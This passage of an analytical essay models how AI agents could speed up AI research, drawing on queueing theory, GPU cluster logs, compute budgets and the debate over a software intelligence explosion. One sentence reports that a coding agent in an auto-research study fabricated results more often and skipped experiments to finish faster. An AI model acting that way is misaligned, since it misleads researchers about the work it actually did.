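Their accounts also varied with the size of their experiments. People who worked on small models barely mentioned running experiments as a separate task, while those who trained large ones described it as a serious job, and one of them kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs. When Owen asked how much time an agent would save if it could implement and run well-defined experiments, one researcher said 60% of their time and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". These are impressions, and Owen recommended measuring researchers' time directly, for example by screen recording. Epoch AI has since suggested that surveys could be based on its detailed list of research tasks.

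METR used screen recordings in its 2025 trial with open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing. The trial covered ordinary software work with older tools, but it shows that AI can add a new kind of waiting to the human stages.

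*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports that one researcher spent about 80 hours over ten days on a study of AI-generated exam questions. Agents wrote all the content, but the researcher spent about 42 hours building and operating the pipeline, 10 preparing data, 8 framing the problem, and 20 designing the evaluation and interpreting the results. If other projects are similar, better agents could still take over much of the human work.

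The balance is different when agents do the whole job. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, agents had 16 or 24 hours and eight GPUs to improve a small model. In the runs with usable records, they spent between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time waiting for training and for results to be graded. On a mathematics task, the share was at least 76% for all six agents. The agents had their own GPUs, so most of this was run time rather than waiting for a shared cluster. If waiting takes 80% of a cycle, even an agent that thinks and codes instantly can shorten the cycle by only a fifth.

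Short cycles aren't always a good sign. All three agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) spent most of their time on experiments. Claude Code took 13.0 hours in total, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. But Kimi Code also had a higher rate of fabrication and didn't use its full compute budget for experiments, so some of its speed may have come from skipping work.

### Speeding up only the human work

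An idea might take ten days to produce a result, with five days of human work, two in the queue and three running. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the human work.

| | Human | Queue | Run | Cycle time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Human work 4 times faster | 1.25 | 2 | 3 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| Instant human work | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Human work 4 times faster, longer queue | 1.25 | 5 | 3 | 9.25 | 1.08 |

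The middle two rows illustrate Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. If a fraction $f$ of the time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Here $f$ is 0.5, so $S$ is 1.6 for $s = 4$ and can never exceed 2. In the second row, queueing and running also rise from 50% to 80% of the cycle. OpenAI warns of this kind of shift when it says that the least automatable tasks will become the bottlenecks.

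In the last row, researchers use the time they saved to submit more runs, and the queue grows to five days, which erases almost all of the gain. With a queue of 5.75 days, the cycle would take ten days again, even though every researcher would truthfully report working four times as fast. Queues respond this strongly only on a cluster that is already close to full use.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the limiting form $1/(1-f)$, which applies when automated tasks take negligible time. METR calls this conservative because it excludes researchers substituting fast tasks for slow ones.

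Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, discuss why the law may be too pessimistic. They imagine an AI system that speeds up coding about 100 times and guess that algorithmic progress would become about five times as fast. They multiply several effects:

- Laboratories could concentrate their compute on the most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times).
- Researchers could choose smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
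- Agents could catch bugs before a run and stop hopeless runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Identical AI coders might share blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Their model combines these ranges into a factor of 5.8, which they round down to 5. All the inputs are guesses, but most of the mechanisms are sensible, and several shorten the run stage or remove iterations. The formula holds for a given set of stages and doesn't require the laboratory to keep running the same experiments.

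Suppose compute in the ten-day example is concentrated on one team, which can then skip the queue and run experiments five times as fast. If human work still takes five days, the team's cycle falls to 5.6 days, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If human work is instant, the cycle falls to 0.6 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly estimate that five times the compute might make a team 1.5 times as fast today, and about 5 times as fast once coding takes almost no time. Other teams would have to wait, though, so the average cycle time would improve much less than the favoured team's.

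They also object that AI could help researchers choose better experiments. If the average experiment became twice as valuable, progress could double without any stage getting faster. This is a good objection to using Amdahl's law as a limit on progress, but the law still limits cycle time. The average idea would still take ten days, while the validated yield would rise.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general model in which a laboratory can shift its budget towards bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do a share $\gamma$ of research tasks, starts out exactly as cost-effective as people and then becomes so productive that those tasks cost almost nothing. His equations imply a maximum speed-up of

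$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{(\theta-1)/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0,$$

where a more negative $\theta$ means that slow tasks hold back the others more severely. For $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 2 with the most severe bottlenecks, as in Amdahl's law, but 4 with $\theta = -1$. A laboratory can use its savings to buy chips and shorten the queue. It can't always buy a shorter run, because each step of training depends on the one before.

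The human stages may also shrink less than expected, because people find new things to do in them. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about the value of AI separately from its effect on speed in a survey of 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers. Its example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. If the researcher would otherwise have done without one, building it makes the analysis stage longer, though perhaps better.

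### Working on more ideas at once

Researchers can also start other work while they wait. Most participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026) worked with two to four AI coding sessions at once, usually because they were idle while waiting for a single agent. Parallel sessions accounted for 45.3% of their coding.

The identity that linked the two measures earlier, known as Little's law, describes the effect:

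$$\text{work in progress} = \text{throughput} \times \text{cycle time}.$$

By Little's law, throughput equals the number of ideas in progress divided by the average time each takes. This holds for long-run averages as long as ideas are started and finished at the same rate, however much they vary and whatever order they finish in. A researcher with 4 ideas in progress, each taking 10 days, completes 0.4 ideas a day. With 12 in progress at 20 days each, the researcher completes 0.6 a day. Research has sped up if measured by throughput, which rose by half, but slowed down if measured by cycle time, which doubled.

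Whether the researcher is better off running more ideas at once depends on how much the ideas build on one another. In 60 days, they can finish 24 ideas in six rounds of 4, using each round's results to plan the next, or 36 ideas in three rounds of 12. Rounds of 12 are better for testing a list of unrelated tweaks, but the extra rounds are more useful for finding out why a model fails.

The researcher's attention also limits throughput. A researcher who completes 0.4 ideas a day can give each one at most 2.5 days of attention, and one who completes 0.6 can give each about 1.7. Tripling the number of ideas in progress therefore works only if agents can do more of each one unsupervised, or if the researcher thinks less about each.

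Little's law also offers an easy way to check reported figures. If a company that publishes experiments per person also published the average number each person has in progress, readers could calculate the mean cycle time without start dates. Forgotten ideas left in the log would inflate the result. If the researcher with 4 live ideas also had 6 dead ones logged, the implied cycle time would be 25 days instead of 10.

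Eli Lifland's simulation includes both the slow stages and the limit on parallel work. He coded it in early 2024, according to *Takeoff Forecast*, and describes it in his unfinished notes, *Pseudocode for the model*. Ten research teams draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own times for experiment design, software design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with research taste $T$ looks at $T$ random experiments and picks the one with the highest expected gain per unit of human time.

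A team can have at most three experiments in progress and starts a new one only when all its current ones are running. When a run finishes, the team analyses it and algorithmic efficiency improves. Better algorithms make the AI more capable. A more capable AI speeds up every stage except the run itself, although better monitoring can reduce the effective run time.

Under these rules, throughput can rise by a larger factor than cycle time falls. In the ten-day example without its queue, each experiment needs five days of the team's work and three days of running. Each therefore takes at least eight days, and the team completes at most one every five days. If the team's work becomes instant, each experiment takes three days, and the team can keep three running at once and complete one a day. Throughput rises fivefold, while cycle time falls by a factor of about 2.7.

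The simulation is a way to explore assumptions and provides no evidence about real laboratories. Lifland chose its constants so that a typical run without automation looked reasonable, and he and Kokotajlo write that they haven't had time to explore the approach in detail. The total time for an experiment in the notes also excludes time spent in a queue, so extra submissions never delay other teams.

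### Faster feedback or more autonomy

Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that, for now, the length of researchers' feedback loops matters more than whether AI can do research alone. He lists tasks AI could do to shorten the loop, including turning instructions into code, launching runs, fixing small deployment problems, checking for bugs, spotting anomalies in data and alerting researchers when an experiment goes wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can train AI on them fairly easily, partly by recording how their own staff do them. Research taste is harder to train because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good.

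The ten-day example supports much of this. Suppose Paleka's tasks make up four of the five days of human work and AI makes them four times as fast, while the researcher still spends a full day thinking about the results. Human work falls to two days and the cycle to seven, a speed-up of 1.43 times. A fully autonomous AI researcher that worked instantly would reduce the cycle to five days. The assistant therefore saves three of the five days that full automation would save, even though it chooses no experiments and could score zero on a test of whether AI can complete research projects alone.

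The example leaves out some advantages of autonomy. If a run finishes at six in the evening and the researcher reads the result at nine the next morning, the result sits unread for 15 hours. Over four iterations, that adds up to two and a half days. An agent allowed to choose the next run could save that time. Agents that need little supervision also let a researcher keep 12 ideas going instead of 4. Paleka's argument is therefore strongest when each experiment depends on the last, and weaker for broad searches through many independent ideas.

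One researcher Owen interviewed said that when the work is truly new, writing the code yourself and keeping track of each decision helps you debug it later. Researchers who delegate the code may understand their results less well and need longer to analyse them. If that adds a day, the assisted cycle takes eight days instead of seven.

Faster feedback and autonomy both depend on how long experiments wait in the queue. If the wait grows from two days to five, the assisted researcher is back to a ten-day cycle, with two days of human work and three of running.

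## What cluster records show about queues, job sizes and failed runs

The operators of several GPU clusters have published how long jobs wait and how many fail, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have done so for their researchers' jobs. The published figures come mostly from scheduler logs, which record each job's timing, number of GPUs and final status. A job here is one submission to the scheduler, so a long training run that stops and restarts can appear as several jobs.

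Four sets of records are especially useful:

- **Microsoft, October to December 2017.** Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied 96,260 jobs from teams that trained models for products, such as speech and image recognition.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory, March to August 2023.** *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers about 684,000 GPU jobs on two clusters used to develop language models, with 4,704 GPUs between them.
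- **Meta, 11 months in 2023 and 2024.** Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 4 million jobs on two research clusters with 24,000 GPUs in total.
- **SAKURA internet, early 2025.** Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that a single project, developing a medical language model, had to itself.

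All four date from before agents did much of the work at AI companies, so conditions at OpenAI or Anthropic today may be quite different.

### How long jobs wait

Most of Microsoft's jobs started quickly. In one large group's queue, 10% of single-GPU jobs waited at least ten minutes, as did 25% of jobs that needed more than four GPUs. Waits were far longer on another shared cluster, for which *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports a median wait, over ten days of records, of nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. At two days per round, an idea that took four rounds of multi-GPU tests would spend eight days in the queue.

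Yet average GPU utilisation on that cluster was only 29%, so a long queue doesn't mean that every GPU is working. Some GPUs are assigned to jobs that are loading data or doing other work that doesn't use them. Others are free but scattered across many servers. Large training jobs need all their GPUs at once, preferably on a few neighbouring servers that can exchange data quickly. When two-thirds of Microsoft's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of its servers were completely empty. Jeon and colleagues attribute about 80% of waiting time to this scattering, and the rest to groups that had used up their quotas.

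Small jobs sometimes wait longer than large ones. In Shanghai, evaluations were the smallest and shortest jobs but waited longest, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pre-training. Meta's largest runs also waited less than average. A developer's average queue wait therefore depends heavily on which jobs it prioritises and how many of each kind it has. On the newer Shanghai cluster, 92.9% of jobs were evaluations, so the average wait across all jobs would be close to the average for evaluations, even if a researcher testing a new training method hardly waited at all.

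A job can also wait more than once. On the larger of Meta's clusters, 10% of jobs ended because a job with higher priority took their GPUs. In one case, a 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times in the process. Kokolis and colleagues include these repeated waits in a measure they call the effective training time ratio,

$$\text{ETTR} = \frac{R}{Q + R + U},$$

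where $R$ is productive running time, $Q$ all the time spent in queues, and $U$ the time spent restarting, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work. They estimate a ratio of about 0.9 for long runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs with the highest priority, assuming that researchers save checkpoints at the best possible intervals. A run that needs nine days of productive training would then take ten.

### A few jobs use most of the compute

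In every set of records with the relevant figures, most jobs are small and most GPU time goes to a few large ones.

| Cluster | Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, newer cluster | evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Shanghai, newer cluster | pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Meta | smaller than one server (eight GPUs) | over 90% | under 10% |
| Meta | about 4,000 GPUs | under 1% | 12% |
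| SAKURA internet | one server | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| SAKURA internet | 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |

On the newer Shanghai cluster, evaluations made up 93% of jobs but used 0.8% of GPU time, while pre-training made up 3% of jobs and used 94% of GPU time. The average pre-training job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation. If the laboratory had doubled its evaluations, its job count would have nearly doubled but its GPU time would have barely changed. A job count is therefore almost useless for finding out where the compute went unless jobs are weighted by compute or grouped by size.

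The difference in actual computation may be even larger. At SAKURA internet, median GPU utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers but 23.4% for jobs on one server. Many of the single-server jobs prepared data or evaluated models and left the GPUs idle much of the time.

Few of the jobs would count as experiments under the rules given earlier. The newer Shanghai cluster ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months. All but about 1,400 were evaluations, many of them routine checks of saved models. Of those 1,400, about 640 were pre-training jobs, some of which were restarts of the same run after a fault.

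How a log counts retries also affects the number of jobs and their average duration. Microsoft's scheduler automatically retried failed jobs, and its log records all attempts at a job as one job. According to *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), a study of clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime, counting each attempt separately would lower the average duration in Microsoft's log to 17,398 seconds, or 4.8 hours.

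The mix of job sizes also changes during a project. The team using SAKURA internet's cluster regularly submitted jobs for 17 to 32 servers while it trained existing models on additional data. From mid-February 2025, when it probably turned to fine-tuning, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more frequent. A developer that made the same change could run more jobs a month without doing research any faster.

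### How OpenAI divided its compute

OpenAI has released no job log, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models.

The total comes from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, which partly relied on projections. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It then estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Even the top of all three ranges gives about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The exact share is uncertain, but it is fairly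 safe to conclude that final runs used a minority of the compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

It is less clear how much of the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments. Epoch AI later summarised its finding as "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", but the $4.5 billion also includes spending on synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year, including $1.8 billion to run its models for users. If synthetic data and unreleased models took more than about $1.1 billion, experiments accounted for less than half of the total.

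These shares are also shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs usually do less work per hour in experiments than in final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Experiments therefore probably used a smaller share of the FLOP than of the money.

The share of compute left for experiments may have grown since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, while GPT-5, released that year, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5.

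The estimate also matters for Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments. They assumed one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, which matches the press reports of $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguished research from training. If everything except the final training runs was research, the ratio of research to training compute would be nine to one, and OpenAI could run 27 times as many experiments.

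### Failed and cancelled jobs

A job counts as failed if it stops with an error and as cancelled if a user ends it. Figures for the GPU time used by failed and cancelled jobs are available for three of the clusters.

| Cluster | Failed jobs, share of all jobs | Failed jobs, share of GPU time | Cancelled jobs, share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 17.2% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | about 40% | about 10% | over 60% |
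| SAKURA internet | 16.9% | 0.3% | 73.5% |

On the two language-model clusters, failed jobs used little compute because most failed early. The most common errors in Shanghai were programming mistakes involving data types and attempts to open files that didn't exist. Half of these jobs stopped within about 25 seconds. Infrastructure faults, such as broken links between GPUs, caused only 11% of failures but accounted for 82% of the GPU time that failed jobs used.

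The measured failure rate also depends on the records used. According to program logs from the newer Shanghai cluster, only 6.7% of evaluation tasks had errors. Since evaluations made up 92.9% of the cluster's jobs, its overall failure rate would have been about 13% even if every other job had failed. That is far below the rate of about 40% in the scheduler's records for the two clusters. The program logs may cover a different set of jobs, or the scheduler may count some jobs as failures even though their logs contain no recognisable error.

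On Meta's larger cluster, 24% of jobs failed with a program error. Hardware faults affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU running time. Much less than 18.7% was lost, because a job can resume from its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, a job loses half an hour of work per fault on average.

Larger jobs fail more often because a single broken part can stop the whole job. Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between hardware failures, compared with 47.7 days for eight-GPU jobs. At that rate, hardware failures would interrupt a week of training on 1,024 GPUs about 21 times. A developer's failure rate will probably rise when it moves to larger experiments, even if its hardware and researchers are as good as before.

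### Four things people call waste

The claim that a laboratory wastes compute on failed experiments can mean four different things, and a scheduler's log can reliably show only one of them.

| What happened | Usual status in the log | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software crashed | failed, or cancelled if the job froze | error messages and hardware checks |
| A bug made the result invalid | completed | a review of the code and data |
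| The run duplicated a known result | completed | a record of earlier experiments |
| A sound test found no improvement | completed | the hypothesis, the result and the test's power |

Suppose out of 100 jobs, 15 crash, 10 have invalid results, 10 duplicate earlier work by accident, 50 are sound tests that show no improvement, and 15 show an improvement. The scheduler records 85 completed jobs. If careless coding raised the number of invalid results to 40 and reduced the sound tests showing no improvement to 20, the scheduler would still record 85 completed jobs.

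Even crashes are sometimes hard to identify. In Shanghai, some jobs froze without an error message and occupied their GPUs until someone noticed and cancelled them. Kokolis and colleagues warn that one common error, a time-out while GPUs exchange data, can come from a faulty network or from a bug in the researcher's own program.

An invalid run can show no sign of trouble in the scheduler's records, as with the attempts described earlier in which an agent pointed its training software at the wrong folder. To find such a mistake, someone has to check what the software loaded.

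Logs can show some kinds of duplication, such as repeated failures. For the eight most common causes of failure at Microsoft, the average affected job failed 2.3 times and the average affected user had 38.8 failures. One engineer submitted a series of jobs that all ran out of memory in the same way. Duplicated results are much harder to detect, because when two completed jobs have the same code and settings, the second may be an oversight or a deliberate repeat with a new seed to guard against false positives.

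Sound tests that find nothing are rarely a waste, provided they have enough statistical power for their null results to count.

### Why people cancel jobs

Cancelled jobs used most of the GPU time on both language-model clusters. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only about 20–50% of resources go to jobs that complete, and concludes that clusters need to handle failures better. Konishi and colleagues, however, see the cancellations on their cluster mainly as good practice. Researchers rarely know in advance how long a model should train, so they set a high maximum and stop the job when the model no longer improves, which the scheduler records as a cancellation even though the run succeeded.

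The Shanghai researchers also mention less welcome reasons for cancelling jobs. Users stopped jobs that had frozen, and they stopped others to adjust the settings after the loss suddenly rose. The log records all these cases as "cancelled" without giving the reason, so readers can't separate them.

Microsoft's records suggest that researchers should have cancelled jobs more often. Jeon and colleagues had training-loss data for about 2,500 jobs. About three-quarters of the completed jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest loss after 40% of their passes through the training data. On average, completed jobs spent 62% of their GPU time reducing the loss by the last 0.1%.

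In language-model research, however, a 0.1% difference in loss can matter. At a loss of 3.28, the target in the NanoGPT speedrun, 0.1% is about 0.003, the margin Wen, Hall and colleagues required before they changed an optimiser's settings. Loss curves can also cross late in training, so stopping a run that is clearly going wrong is safer than stopping two promising runs early and picking the leader.

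### When a low failure rate is a bad sign

A laboratory can achieve a low failure rate by testing only ideas it already expects to work, so rewarding low failure rates can encourage less productive teams. Suppose one team tests changes that each have a 50% chance of saving 1% of training compute, while another tests changes that each have a 10% chance of saving 10%. The second team's ideas fail nine times out of ten, but they save an average of 1% per experiment, twice as much as the first team's.

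Crashes also depend on how ambitious the research is, though to a lesser extent. A new architecture on a thousand GPUs is much more likely to crash than familiar code on a few. But many crashes are unrelated to ambition. Jeon and colleagues recommend first trying each job briefly on a single GPU or a small pool of machines, which would catch simple errors without making research more cautious.

Better monitoring can also make a cluster look less reliable. When Meta added new hardware checks, its measured failure rate tended to rise because the checks detected faults that had probably already been there.

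### What the logs leave out

None of these logs records the hypothesis a job was testing. Shanghai's scheduler stored each job's submission, start and end times, final status, requested resources and working folder. The researchers had to infer the job's type from details such as its name and the division that ran it. These details were enough to distinguish pre-training from evaluation, but not to group jobs that tested the same idea. Without that grouping, nobody can use the logs to count experiments, measure cycle times or determine how many ideas worked.

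Microsoft and Shanghai AI Laboratory have released their job-level data. Of the four organisations, Meta is the closest to a frontier developer. Kokolis and colleagues provide summary statistics for Meta clusters that trained some of its earlier language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published anything comparable, so outsiders can't check whether agents have made those companies' jobs smaller, more numerous or more likely to crash.

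## When compute rather than staff limits the number of experiments

However quickly its researchers write code, a laboratory can complete only as many experiments as its chips have room for:

$$\text{experiments per month} \le \frac{\text{compute available per month}}{\text{mean compute per experiment}}.$$

A cluster that supplies 100,000 GPU-hours a month can complete at most 100 experiments averaging 1,000 GPU-hours each. A few large experiments can greatly reduce the number that fit. If one of the 100 uses 50,000 GPU-hours, the other 99 average about 505, and dropping the large one would make room for about 99 more of that size.

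The compute available for experiments excludes what is used for main training runs, serving customers and running the agents themselves. If agents took up 10% of the cluster in this example, the limit would fall from 100 experiments to 90. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect is. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much compute developers use to run AI models for their own research, and found none.

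When a laboratory has plenty of spare compute, faster coding produces more experiments. As it nears its compute limit, the extra experiments have to wait, be scaled down or run on newly bought chips. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Queues on a busy cluster

Waits become long before a cluster is full. In the simplest queueing model, one server handles one job at a time, and

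$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{mean run time},$$

where $u$ is the share of time the server is busy. At 50% use, the average job waits as long as an average run takes. At 80% it waits 4 times as long, at 95% 19 times and at 99% 99 times.

The table applies this formula to the cluster above, modeled as a single server that runs one experiment at a time on all its chips.

| Submitted a month | Mean size (GPU-hours) | Time busy | Completed a month | Mean wait |
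|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 80% | 80 | 1.2 days |
| 95 | 1,000 | 95% | 95 | 5.7 days |
| 120 | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | keeps growing |
| 120 | 600 | 72% | 120 | 0.5 days |

If agents help researchers submit 95 experiments a month instead of 80, throughput rises by 19% but the wait becomes nearly five times as long. If they submit 120, the backlog grows by 20 experiments every month. After six months, a new experiment waits behind 120 others for about 36 days.

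In the last row, the researchers have made their experiments 40% smaller. They complete 50% more experiments than at the start and wait less than half as long, while using 10% less compute. Throughput and cycle time have both improved, but neither measure shows why. The laboratory has become faster if the smaller experiments give the same answers as the original ones, but otherwise it is getting worse answers sooner.

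The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random at a steady average rate, that run times follow an exponential distribution (many short runs and a few long ones), that the server takes jobs in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real clusters differ in ways that can shorten or lengthen waits. Running many jobs at once shortens them. With ten identical servers, the mean wait is 0.2 times the mean run time at 80% use and 1.7 times at 95%, still an eightfold increase.

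Longer tails in the run times, by contrast, increase waits. For a single server, the wait is $(1+c^2)/2$ times the figure in the formula, where $c$ is the standard deviation of run times divided by their mean. An exponential distribution has $c = 1$. With $c = 3$, which is plausible given how unequal experiments are, waits are five times as long. Large jobs can also wait even when a cluster is half empty if the free chips are scattered, as seen in Microsoft's records. The model is therefore useful for estimating how sharply waits rise as a cluster fills up, but it poorly predicts how many days a particular job will wait.

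### A formula for experiment throughput

The capacity limit is rigid only if experiments stay the same size. With more help, researchers can often get an answer with less compute. A forecasting model published in December 2025 allows for this kind of trade. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an attempt to predict when AI will automate coding and then AI research, and one of its components is experiment throughput:

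$$X = \left[\alpha\,\big(C^{\zeta}\big)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,\big(L^{\lambda}\big)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $C$ is experiment compute and $L$ is coding labour, human and AI combined, both measured relative to a starting level of 1. This is the same kind of production function that Kwa used for code and other work, and $\rho$ again determines how easily one input replaces the other. The reported medians are −0.155 for $\rho$, 0.65 for $\zeta$ and 0.5 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a hundred times as many coders working in parallel count as only ten times as much labour, because they duplicate and wait for one another's work. Extra compute also has diminishing returns, but they are milder.

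The weight $\alpha$ measures how much compute matters compared with labour at the start. With equal weights, chosen for illustration, the formula gives these results.

| Change | Throughput |
|---|---|
| 10 times the coding labour | 1.7 times |
| 100 times the coding labour | 2.9 times |
| 10 times the compute | 2.0 times |
| 10 times both | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited coding labour | about 87 times |

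$X$ is best understood as a measure of useful experimentation, with a discount for crowding. It can't be a plain count of experiments, because ten times the staff with ten times the chips could run ten copies of the original laboratory and complete ten times as many experiments, but $X$ rises only 3.7 times. A developer that compared its job count with $X$ would think it was far ahead of what the model predicts.

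The results also depend heavily on $\alpha$. If compute has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, ten times the coding labour gives 1.4 times the throughput, and unlimited labour gives only 10 times. OpenAI's staff survey provides a rough check on the weights. The median answers valued agents at 40% of a team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If losing 40% of headcount is as bad as losing 30% of compute, compute has a weight of about 0.52 in this formula, close to the equal weights used above. This is weak support, because headcount includes people who do much more than code.

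The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it based only some of the model's parameters on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Its 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. In its simulations, better coding automation matters less as experiment compute runs short. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thinks this may be too pessimistic for the later stages, because a laboratory with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The model doesn't include this possibility.

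### The dispute over substitution

Most of the argument about $\rho$ comes from a debate about whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off a "software intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress without more chips. If labour can't replace compute, such an explosion would soon stall.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, equals $1/(1-\rho)$. When $\rho$ is negative, $\sigma$ is below 1, and adding labour to a fixed amount of compute cannot raise research speed above a certain limit. The table shows research speed relative to the start, with equal weights and no discount for crowding.

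| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

People who disagree completely about how unlimited labour would affect research may predict similar effects from a tenfold increase. A developer that measured its throughput before and after a tenfold increase in coding would therefore learn little about how a thousandfold increase would affect research.

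Epoch AI researchers have argued that compute is a strong bottleneck. They said that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used one from a 2014 study of American manufacturing. That study put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of roughly −0.4. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would stall before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

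Tom Davidson replies to this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. Estimates from factories usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, so applying them to AI research requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI workers could become smarter and faster as well. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and economists' estimates of $\rho$ rise towards zero. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise in this way in days or weeks.

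Davidson also objects that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the algorithms allow. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's compute could support has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues support his claim that the number has fallen. The supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year, while the compute used for leading training runs has grown 4 to 5 times. At those rates, the number of runs of that size that the chips could support would fall by between a sixth and a third each year.

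Some past progress in algorithms may have depended on the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scales, such as the Transformer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a laboratory with a fixed cluster couldn't count on repeating the last decade's progress, however many researchers it had.

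Some defenders of the intelligence explosion argue that a laboratory short of compute could aim for a smaller main model and run many experiments near that size. Using 1,000 times less training compute would set the laboratory back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, by one estimate, but it might recover quickly if research at the smaller size were 100 times as fast. However, a small model may lack the ability that researchers want to study. Researchers probably could not have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

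Davidson also objects that the low values of $\rho$ imply too tight a limit on the speed of progress. With $\rho$ at −0.4, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. He finds any limit below 10 implausible, given how much such researchers could do to shrink, redesign and cut short experiments. He thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, though he says these are judgements, not measurements. He adds that the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high, since the table shows a threefold difference after three orders of magnitude.

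Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important, and the last is that some ways of improving AI don't need large experiments. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, or improve the software around a model rather than the model itself. In the formula, a shortage of one input holds back everything, but Davidson expects developers to switch to whichever route compute limits least. His argument works only if at least one of these routes can improve AI far enough without large experiments.

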